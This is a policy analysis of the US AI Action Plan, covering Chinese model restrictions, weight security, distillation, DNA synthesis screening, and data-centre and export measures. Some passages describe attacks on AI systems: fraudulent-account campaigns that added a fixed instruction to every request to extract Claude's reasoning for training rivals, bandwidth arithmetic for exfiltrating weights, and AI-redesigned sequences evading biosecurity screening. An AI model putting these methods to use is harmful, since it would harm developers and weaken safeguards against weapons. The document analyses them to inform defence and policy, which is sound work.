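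The government has started by restricting its own use of the models. Homeland Security's order covers only DeepSeek, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. The two House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

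The pending bills would also affect American software companies. Under the FIREWALL Act, an agency could not buy an application built on a restricted Chinese model, whoever wrote the rest of it. The Senate's version for the Defense Department covers models substantially derived from a Chinese one, by retraining it, merging it with another or training on its answers. A supplier would therefore need to know the history of every model in its product, which could be difficult even for a careful company because a developer can rename a model without disclosing its origin.

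The coding tool Cursor shows why some officials want companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Its maker, Anysphere, acknowledged in 2026 that it had based its new model on Kimi, according to PBS, but programmers using the tool had no easy way to tell. Under the plan Treasury and OSTP discussed in November, companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. Public pressure may have some effect without a rule, since Anysphere had already told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But a disclosure rule would not make American open models better or cheaper.

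China could also end the supply. Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. American companies could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind each year. The plan's case for American open models would then matter most to the startups it was written for, since many of them could not afford closed models, which cost many times as much.

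## Protecting frontier models from theft

A developer that keeps its weights private can fix or withdraw a model only while nobody else has a copy. In one recommended action on this problem, the White House called for the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to collaborate with leading developers so that companies can "actively protect AI innovations" against hackers, disloyal insiders and other dangers.

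The plan's sentence on protecting "AI innovations" sets no security standard or deadline, and it assigns no one to inspect the result. The term could mean weights, unpublished training methods or the design of a computing cluster, which need different kinds of protection. Companies also don't have to tell the government if they discover a theft, so officials could hear about one late or not at all.

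### How far ordinary security is from stopping a state

The usual measure of a developer's security comes from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes by capability. A developer's security level corresponds to the most capable class it could probably stop.

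| Level | Attackers | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking units on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
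| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company that follows normal industry practice is at roughly level 2. An attacker at level 5 has a hundred thousand times the budget of one at level 2, and can also intercept communications or recruit an employee. RAND thought stopping such an attacker would take years of investment and help from national security agencies.

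Some defences are simple in principle, such as capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a model's weights. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes. A thief inside the network could send that out in 40 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the same theft would take about five weeks, which gives the security team far more time to notice. The cap is harder to maintain when the same machines serve millions of customers and hundreds of researchers.

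Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The controls were meant mainly to stop criminals and similar groups, and Anthropic treated states that specifically target the company as out of scope. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended about level 2 for models that could greatly help someone make weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but it did not claim that the company had reached either level. Both companies may have improved their security since, but neither promised in these documents that it could resist an operation that a state had made a top priority.

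The White House used the language of level 5 only for data centres where the government runs models on its most sensitive data. The recommendation does not cover a lab's own training cluster, even if it holds the same weights. A foreign intelligence service would presumably target whichever copy was easier to steal.

### Which of the supporting measures exist

The White House listed several other actions alongside the one on lab security. Most protect the government or companies that use AI, and would help a frontier developer only indirectly.

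The most prominent measure is the AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), whose members warn one another about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first not tied to a particular sector, and that layoffs at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could make it harder to set up. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argued for using the centres that already exist.

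On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan's AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July his comments were still the latest news on CyberScoop's page about the centre. The centre depends on recruiting members and would be unlikely to open without publicity, so it probably did not exist by early December. A separate group that launched in October 2025 also calls itself the AI-ISAC, but it does not appear to be the centre in the plan.

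Companies could already share AI vulnerabilities with the government before the plan. In January 2025, under Biden, CISA published a playbook for voluntary sharing through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. A company reports an incident or flaw, for example through an encrypted web form, and CISA analyses it and passes on what others need to know (CISA, *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet*, 2025). The plan also pushes for agencies to share such information with companies.

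| Measure in the plan | What it would do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-security AI data centres | Protect models that the military and intelligence agencies use | Unclear; agencies may not publish such standards |
| AI-ISAC | Share threat information across critical infrastructure | Under discussion in February; probably not open |
| Changes to federal incident-response playbooks | Add AI to the procedures, and make agencies' security chiefs consult their AI officers and CAISI | Unclear |
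| Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities | Pass flaws that agencies know about to companies | Voluntary channels have existed since before the plan |

The playbooks cover agencies' own systems, so even a completed revision would not include steps for a lab to follow after discovering that someone had copied its weights.

Legal risk also discourages information sharing. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for cooperation with operators of critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The council it replaced had protected participants from liability for what they said in meetings, but the new charter drops that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry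 leaders had relied on that protection to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

### Known thefts

The best-documented conventional cases involve company secrets rather than finished models. In 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for taking hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He already had access to the files as an employee, so better defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him.

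The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it thought the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It may have been right, but it made that judgement alone, and the plan would still leave such judgements to the company.

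Two cases cannot show how common theft is, because a successful one may never come to light.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, does not require breaking into the developer's systems. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes the project and notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to train competitors.

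In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, through more than 3,500 accounts. That averages more than 400 exchanges a day per account if every account was active throughout.

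Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that the operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, the step-by-step working a model produces before it answers. Alibaba then reportedly trained its Qwen models on that reasoning, which teaches a model more than the final answer does. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

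These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it named. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese developers that month and called distillation the core of their strategy. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3, crediting changes in the model's architecture. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, including better engineering and data, while a US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and nobody outside these companies can yet say how much of a particular model's ability came from it.

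### What the government did about distillation

The plan does not mention distillation. The administration took it up on 23 April 2026, when OSTP director Michael Kratsios, in a memo to agency heads, accused mainly China-based actors of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised that the government would warn companies about particular campaigns, develop defences with them and help them coordinate. He also promised to "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable.

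The September advisory advised companies to look for suspicious signs, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. Companies can then vary or shorten the reasoning they show, or quietly send a suspect to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer with unusual habits could therefore get worse answers without knowing why. These methods would probably also miss a project as small as the one in Shanghai, since 5,000 questions look like normal use.

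Rival companies need to share signs of copying, because a copier that one lab blocks can move to another. They had been sharing only limited information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) says narrow sharing would probably be legal but predicts that cautious company lawyers will slow it down. The Law Reform Institute asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Such guidance would make voluntary cooperation work better without requiring anything of the labs.

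Penalties have come more slowly. In April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models and would allow sanctions against them. In July, Commerce officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Bessent threatened sanctions the same month, but none had followed by November.

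The companies' own defences may have achieved more. Anthropic said Zhipu tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, found the defences too hard to beat and turned to the older Opus 4.6. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One anonymous person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is the best public evidence that private defences can slow a competitor, but it depends on that one source, and the Fable case shows that a copier may move to a less protected model.

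### What would show that cooperation is enough

The case for leaving security to companies is stronger for distillation than for theft of weights. A lab loses customers when a rival copies its model into a cheaper imitation, so it has good reason to pay for defences. But if a hostile state stole a model that was good at hacking, much of the harm would fall on banks, hospitals and other countries. Each lab also worries that strict security will slow its researchers while a less careful competitor moves ahead. A common standard would remove that disadvantage, but it could quickly become outdated or force every lab into the same mistakes.

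The most useful evidence on how well labs protect their model weights would come from simulated thefts. A government team with the skills and money of RAND's level 4 could try to copy a decoy file from each lab's real systems, with the lab's consent. Officials could publish how many labs stopped the attack and how many did so on a second attempt, without naming the weaknesses. If the labs agreed to the tests, fixed what the team found and passed later tests, voluntary cooperation would be working. If a lab refused, or failed and kept its best model on the same system, officials would have a strong reason to set a binding standard before a theft, rather than after one as in *AI 2027*.

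If defences against distillation work, Chinese models should improve more slowly as the defences get better. But a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November could also slow them, because it limits Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a way to separate the two effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Defences against distillation should first slow updates to existing models, which depend on data from other models, while the chip rule should mainly delay new flagships that need huge training runs.

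Zhipu released one such update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect. Zhipu says the model performs as well as models three or four times its size. If CAISI tested GLM-5.4 on the private benchmarks it used for GLM-5.2 and found little improvement, that would suggest the labs' defences were working. A large improvement would mean either that Zhipu was still getting the data it needed or that it needed less data than American officials believed.

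## Biosecurity: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Even when a developer no longer controls a model's weights, others can still intervene against biological weapons, because a design must be made into physical material before it can infect anyone. Laboratories often get that material by sending a sequence to a company that makes DNA or RNA to order. In synthesis screening, the company checks what the customer is ordering and who the customer is.

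Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer used an American AI model, a Chinese one or none, which suited an administration that wanted few rules for AI developers. In the plan, the White House wrote that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It placed its firmest requirement on institutions that receive federal research money and, through them, on their DNA suppliers. A president can attach conditions to research grants without waiting for Congress. Frontier developers get most of their money from investment and sales, so a condition on grants would have little effect on them.

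### The three actions

The first action is to require every institution with federal science funding to use only suppliers and synthesis machines that have "robust" sequence screening and customer verification. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the usual procedure at DNA synthesis companies like his. Most screening software compares an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if a stranger ordered it.

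The White House also wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Under the earlier rules, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a single paragraph in which the company "self-attests" to compliance and promises to update the statement if anything changes. The company may have screened carefully, but readers had only its own statement to rely on. Gammack calls the industry's common protocol "largely an honor system" and notes that a supplier may win an order by skipping the checks.

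The second action is for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Without this sharing, a customer that one company turns away can try another, and someone can split an order among several companies so that none of them sees all of it.

The third action calls for CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions to build and update AI evaluations related to national security. It repeats, word for word, an item from the plan's section on frontier models, and it does not mention biology. The repetition suggests that the White House saw the two subjects as connected, but it gives agencies no extra task. Only this action of the three could involve an AI lab, and a lab's part depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements. The biosecurity section does not ask developers to make their models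 refuse dangerous questions, check who is asking, report suspicious users or delay a release.

### From guidance to a condition with penalties

Federal screening policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010, which suppliers turned into an industry standard, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's AI order, which also imposed the reporting duty on AI developers, led to the first policy that made screening a condition of research funding. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology.

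The framework remained in place after Biden's order ended. Its duties for suppliers began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The new version was due in early August, so the plan, published on 23 July, mostly restated a task that OSTP already had.

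OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, a stricter standard was due to start on 13 October 2026 under the old framework, which the president had told agencies to replace. It required suppliers to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from an organism on the government's control lists. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported eleven days before the standard was due to start that the promised guidance had not appeared.

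The White House finally issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out the main terms:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers.
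- Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA chain, through screening software that NIST has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about any order the software flags, and hold on to their records for eight years or more.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
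- NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of worrying sequences and tests how well suppliers and their software catch them.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by recipients of federal money. In July, the administration had attached similar penalties to a policy against funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful.

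On paper, the policy gives the White House the enforcement it asked for in the plan. But its legal basis is the May 2025 order, so it is weak evidence that the plan itself changed anything. The screening rules phase in over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027, so in early December 2026 it was too early to know how strictly agencies would apply them. NIST's work is "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether the money would come, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*.

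The plan's second action is only partly complete. Under the policy, suppliers and screening companies report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. These reports could help officials connect one customer's attempts at several companies, but they don't let suppliers warn one another before they ship.

### Who remains outside the rule

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The White House wrote that agencies should apply the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. A supplier with both federal and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

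This gap also matters for AI developers that now work with physical laboratories. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make a benchmark protein. After about 36,000 trial mixtures, the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Under the November policy, whether such a project must use a certified supplier depends on who pays for it, regardless of what the model can do.

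Congress could make screening mandatory for all gene synthesis companies. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require these companies to screen orders and customers. The House has a bipartisan bill too, and NTI wants sponsors to merge the two early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026. California's AB 1864 would set similar rules in that state.

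American law would still not cover foreign suppliers that sell outside the United States, a criticism Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins made of the November policy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American screening without a treaty.

### How much AI helps an amateur

The case for treating DNA orders as an AI problem depends on whether models help people make dangerous organisms. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

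Few people in either group completed the core tasks, 5.2 percent with the models (about four people) and 6.6 percent without (about five). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

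The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. The models may still have helped, since the range includes both a slight handicap and a more than doubled chance of success. The trial also does not show how much they would help trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice because they can recognise a bad answer.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. Better models would have helped little if the novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill. But newer models may give better advice, so the study's result could soon be outdated.

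Developers had already acted with less certainty than the trial later provided. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological capability, its level for meaningful help to novices, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. The trial tested models of the same generation, but its results do not show whether these precautionary decisions were right.

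### AI-altered sequences and the screening software

AI could also make screening less reliable. The software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, so it could miss a dangerous sequence if AI can change the sequence and keep its function. In computer tests reported in *Science* in October 2025, some protein sequences redesigned by AI got past the screening software. The tests did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper was published.

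That sequence of events favours screening, as long as someone keeps paying for the updates. NIST's verification and testing could give suppliers a reason to install each update, which a one-time certificate would not.

Some of screening's strongest backers are cautious about how long it will remain effective. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), its staff wrote that new laboratory methods make screening gene-length sequences insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may make many current protocols inadequate without further fixes. They would consider giving screening a lower priority if it became less robust. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also objected to the policy's 50-nucleotide cutoff, because a malicious buyer might spread short orders among suppliers.

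### What supporters and critics wanted added

The labs' own safeguards remain the other barrier, and the government has less control over them. UK AISI could help strengthen OpenAI's safeguards because OpenAI had invited the testers. A university can lose federal funding if one of its biologists uses a noncompliant supplier, but neither the plan nor the November policy sets a penalty for an AI developer that switches off its biological filters.

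Most calls for more rules have concerned DNA suppliers. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), ARI asked OSTP to press Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work and to write the funding conditions into law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They argued that a lack of knowledge had kept biological weapons out of most people's reach and that AI might erode that barrier.

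An AI company gives up little by supporting a rule for a different industry. DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, but they have a commercial reason to want competitors to bear the same costs. Self-interest on both sides does not make the proposal bad, since screening would catch some customers whose AI model has no working safeguards.

NTI's Wormuth wants screening to be one layer among several, including managed access, which limits the riskiest tools to people with a legitimate need. For AI, managed access would mean checking who may use a model's most dangerous biological capabilities, a duty the White House did not propose. Gronvall also called screening only one measure among many. She noted that there are other ways to alter DNA and that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether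 an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

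## What developers were offered: data centres, power and exports

The White House set new conditions for laboratories and DNA suppliers, but it offered frontier developers help with getting enough computing power and selling abroad, two of their largest problems. Trump made these offers in Executive Order 14318 on data centres and Executive Order 14320 on exports, two of the three orders he signed on 23 July 2025.

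### Which projects qualify

The text of Executive Order 14318 in the Federal Register defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, such as training models or running them for users. That is about the average demand of 80,000 American homes. To get help, a project must either be a data centre of this size or supply what one depends on, such as power lines, turbines, chips or networking equipment. It must also meet at least one of four tests:

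- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any data centre that meets the order's definition automatically passes the 100-megawatt test, so the $500 million test matters only for supporting projects, such as chip factories and transmission lines. A 60-megawatt data centre cannot qualify, however much it costs and even if a secretary wants to designate it. The order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, but not wind or solar.

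### What the order offers

Much of the help concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. A private data centre usually comes under the act only if it needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money. Some types of action, called categorical exclusions, are exempt from detailed study. Trump gave agencies ten days to list their existing exclusions that could help these projects, and told the Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones.

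Another provision makes it easier to accept federal money. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid gives them too little control to trigger a review. A developer building a $4 billion data centre would benefit from this presumption with a $1.9 billion government loan but not with a $2.1 billion one, though the agency might still find that the larger loan gave it too little control to need a review.

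The faster permit track is FAST-41, a process Congress created in 2015 for large, complicated projects. A federal council can list a qualifying project on a public dashboard with a schedule for its reviews, then move it into the full programme, where agencies coordinate their permits. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to ease rules under several pollution laws and to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. Agencies are to hold one endangered species consultation covering common construction work over the next ten years, instead of a separate one for each project.

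The Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases through a competitive process. The Commerce Secretary is to launch financial support that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order sets no budget for this support, and any new money depends on Congress.

Trump revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which had also offered federal land but expected developers to supply clean power for what they built there. The new order has no such condition.

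### Sites, permits and the limits of federal help

The government acted fastest on its offer of land. The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department named four sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department had started looking for sites months earlier, so the order did little to speed up the selection. A company that wins a lease must still raise the money, find a power supply and build the facilities.

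The White House asked agencies to explore a nationwide wetlands permit for data centres that would require no advance notice and suit the size of modern sites. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers instead added data centres to its existing permit for commercial buildings. That permit still requires notice and allows a project to destroy no more than half an acre of protected waters, so it is most useful to developers that can build around wetlands.

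Electricity is often the harder problem, and the order does not mention connecting data centres to the grid. Grid operators, state regulators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission make most decisions about connections. The commission is an independent agency, and the order gave it no task. In December 2025 the commission told PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, to write clear rules for large users that connect beside a power plant. Such rules could save a developer years.

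The White House also hinted at a demand on developers when it recommended, in the plan, finding new ways for large power users to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. Texas had already gone further with a June 2025 law that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. A data centre can sometimes do this by pausing a training run, but it cannot as easily pause a service that customers are using.

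Local governments can stop a project by refusing to rezone the land, even if a presidential order speeds up its federal permits. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, just before the order.

### What an export package contains

Executive Order 14320 directs the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" AI export packages. It offers selected packages priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, which can cover losses if, for example, a foreign government seizes a project.

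The department invited proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium had to cover five layers of technology:

| Layer | Examples | Main ownership or content rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, cloud services, networking | A package with at least 51 percent American content by value meets the content standard; hardware from a supplier in a country of concern must be disclosed |
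| Data | Data pipelines, labelling systems | No supplier based in or controlled from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | The owner must be at least 51 percent American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for education, healthcare or defence | Same as for data |

"Countries of concern" is a statutory category that includes China. The exception for open-weight models lets an American company offer a European open model if the company deploys and supports the model itself. The exception does not cover Chinese models, so a consortium could not build its package on DeepSeek.

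The biggest supplier in each layer, measured by value, must join the consortium, and an American company with experience abroad must lead it as the "anchor member". A frontier developer that supplies most of a package's models therefore has to join, but it does not have to lead or find a buyer. The department wanted a standing list of packages that American diplomats could show to foreign governments.

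In exceptional cases a foreign company can provide the main hardware or the models, but only for its home market. A French developer, for instance, might supply the models in a package for France but not in one for Germany. The department calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises", a confusing term because newspapers later called the American companies in the programme national champions.

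The security terms are broad. A consortium must describe its privacy and security measures, name the American cybersecurity standards or comparable frameworks they meet, and explain how it will comply with export controls. The Commerce Secretary then consults other officials and decides whether the package is in the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula. None of the criteria requires a CAISI evaluation of the models or sets minimum protection for model weights stored in foreign data centres. The department could have required both in exchange for the help developers were asking for.

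### The packages selected so far

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, following Trump's instruction to say "super intelligence". Several companies lead more than one consortium, so there are 19 different anchor companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

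Salesforce's package shows how a frontier developer could benefit without leading a bid. Its AI agents run on Salesforce's own models and those of other companies, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Shortly before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the companies named, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*.

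Designation can bring a package introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The International Trade Administration warned that it guarantees neither these benefits nor a foreign buyer. A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, opened on 30 November. These groups have to supply only the layers the deal needs, which may suit a buyer that already has data centres and wants only models.

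The main objection is that the programme may not change what companies sell. *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that its purpose should be economic statecraft, not approval of deals that industry would pursue anyway. The call for proposals partly addresses this by treating the case for a package as stronger where American officials can influence a buyer who is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the department could designate a package for any market, and a consortium did not have to name a buyer.

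The number of consortia is weak evidence of whether Winter-Levy and Tawil were right. Better evidence would be consortia winning contracts that a Chinese supplier had been likely to win, or buyers choosing an American package because of a federal loan or a faster licence. It was too early for such evidence two weeks after the first designations.

The largest sales may depend more on agreements between governments. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips to the country. American developers could gain a large market for their models there, but depending on who controls access to the computing power, their competitors could also rent it.

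### What the White House wanted in return

The plan attached few conditions to these offers. It said that the American computing "stack" should be built on American products, and that the energy and telecommunications systems supporting AI should be free of foreign adversaries' technology. Taken literally, the first goal would be difficult for any frontier developer to meet, since most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan.

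Executive Order 14318 does not include either goal. A developer can qualify for land, permits and loans under the order without showing where its equipment came from, though other federal rules may limit what it can buy. The export programme has more detailed conditions, even though its packages serve foreign customers. It also allows exceptions to the 51 percent rule for hardware, which suggests that officials knew the rule would be hard to meet.

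The White House also asked officials to explore location checks on advanced chips. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That would be enough to show that a chip sold to Brazil was still in South America, but a chip near a border would need a closer server.

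By December 2025 Nvidia had built software of this kind that customers could choose to install. The checks may also reduce sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over whether its chips contained tracking or shutdown functions, which the company denied. Malaysia chose a method that does not depend on the chips. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use could help inspectors, because a data centre that reports thousands of chips but uses little electricity may no longer have them.

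Neither method can show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet while the chips stay where the exporter said they would be.

### Computing power in an emergency

The recommendation that could burden a developer most is for the Defense Department to secure priority access to cloud providers' computing power in a national emergency. It comes closest to the powers in the AGI scenarios because it would let the government decide who uses scarce computing power, though it would not change who owns it. An operator that had signed an agreement could not refuse in an emergency without breaking its contract, so a voluntary request would become something like a binding order.

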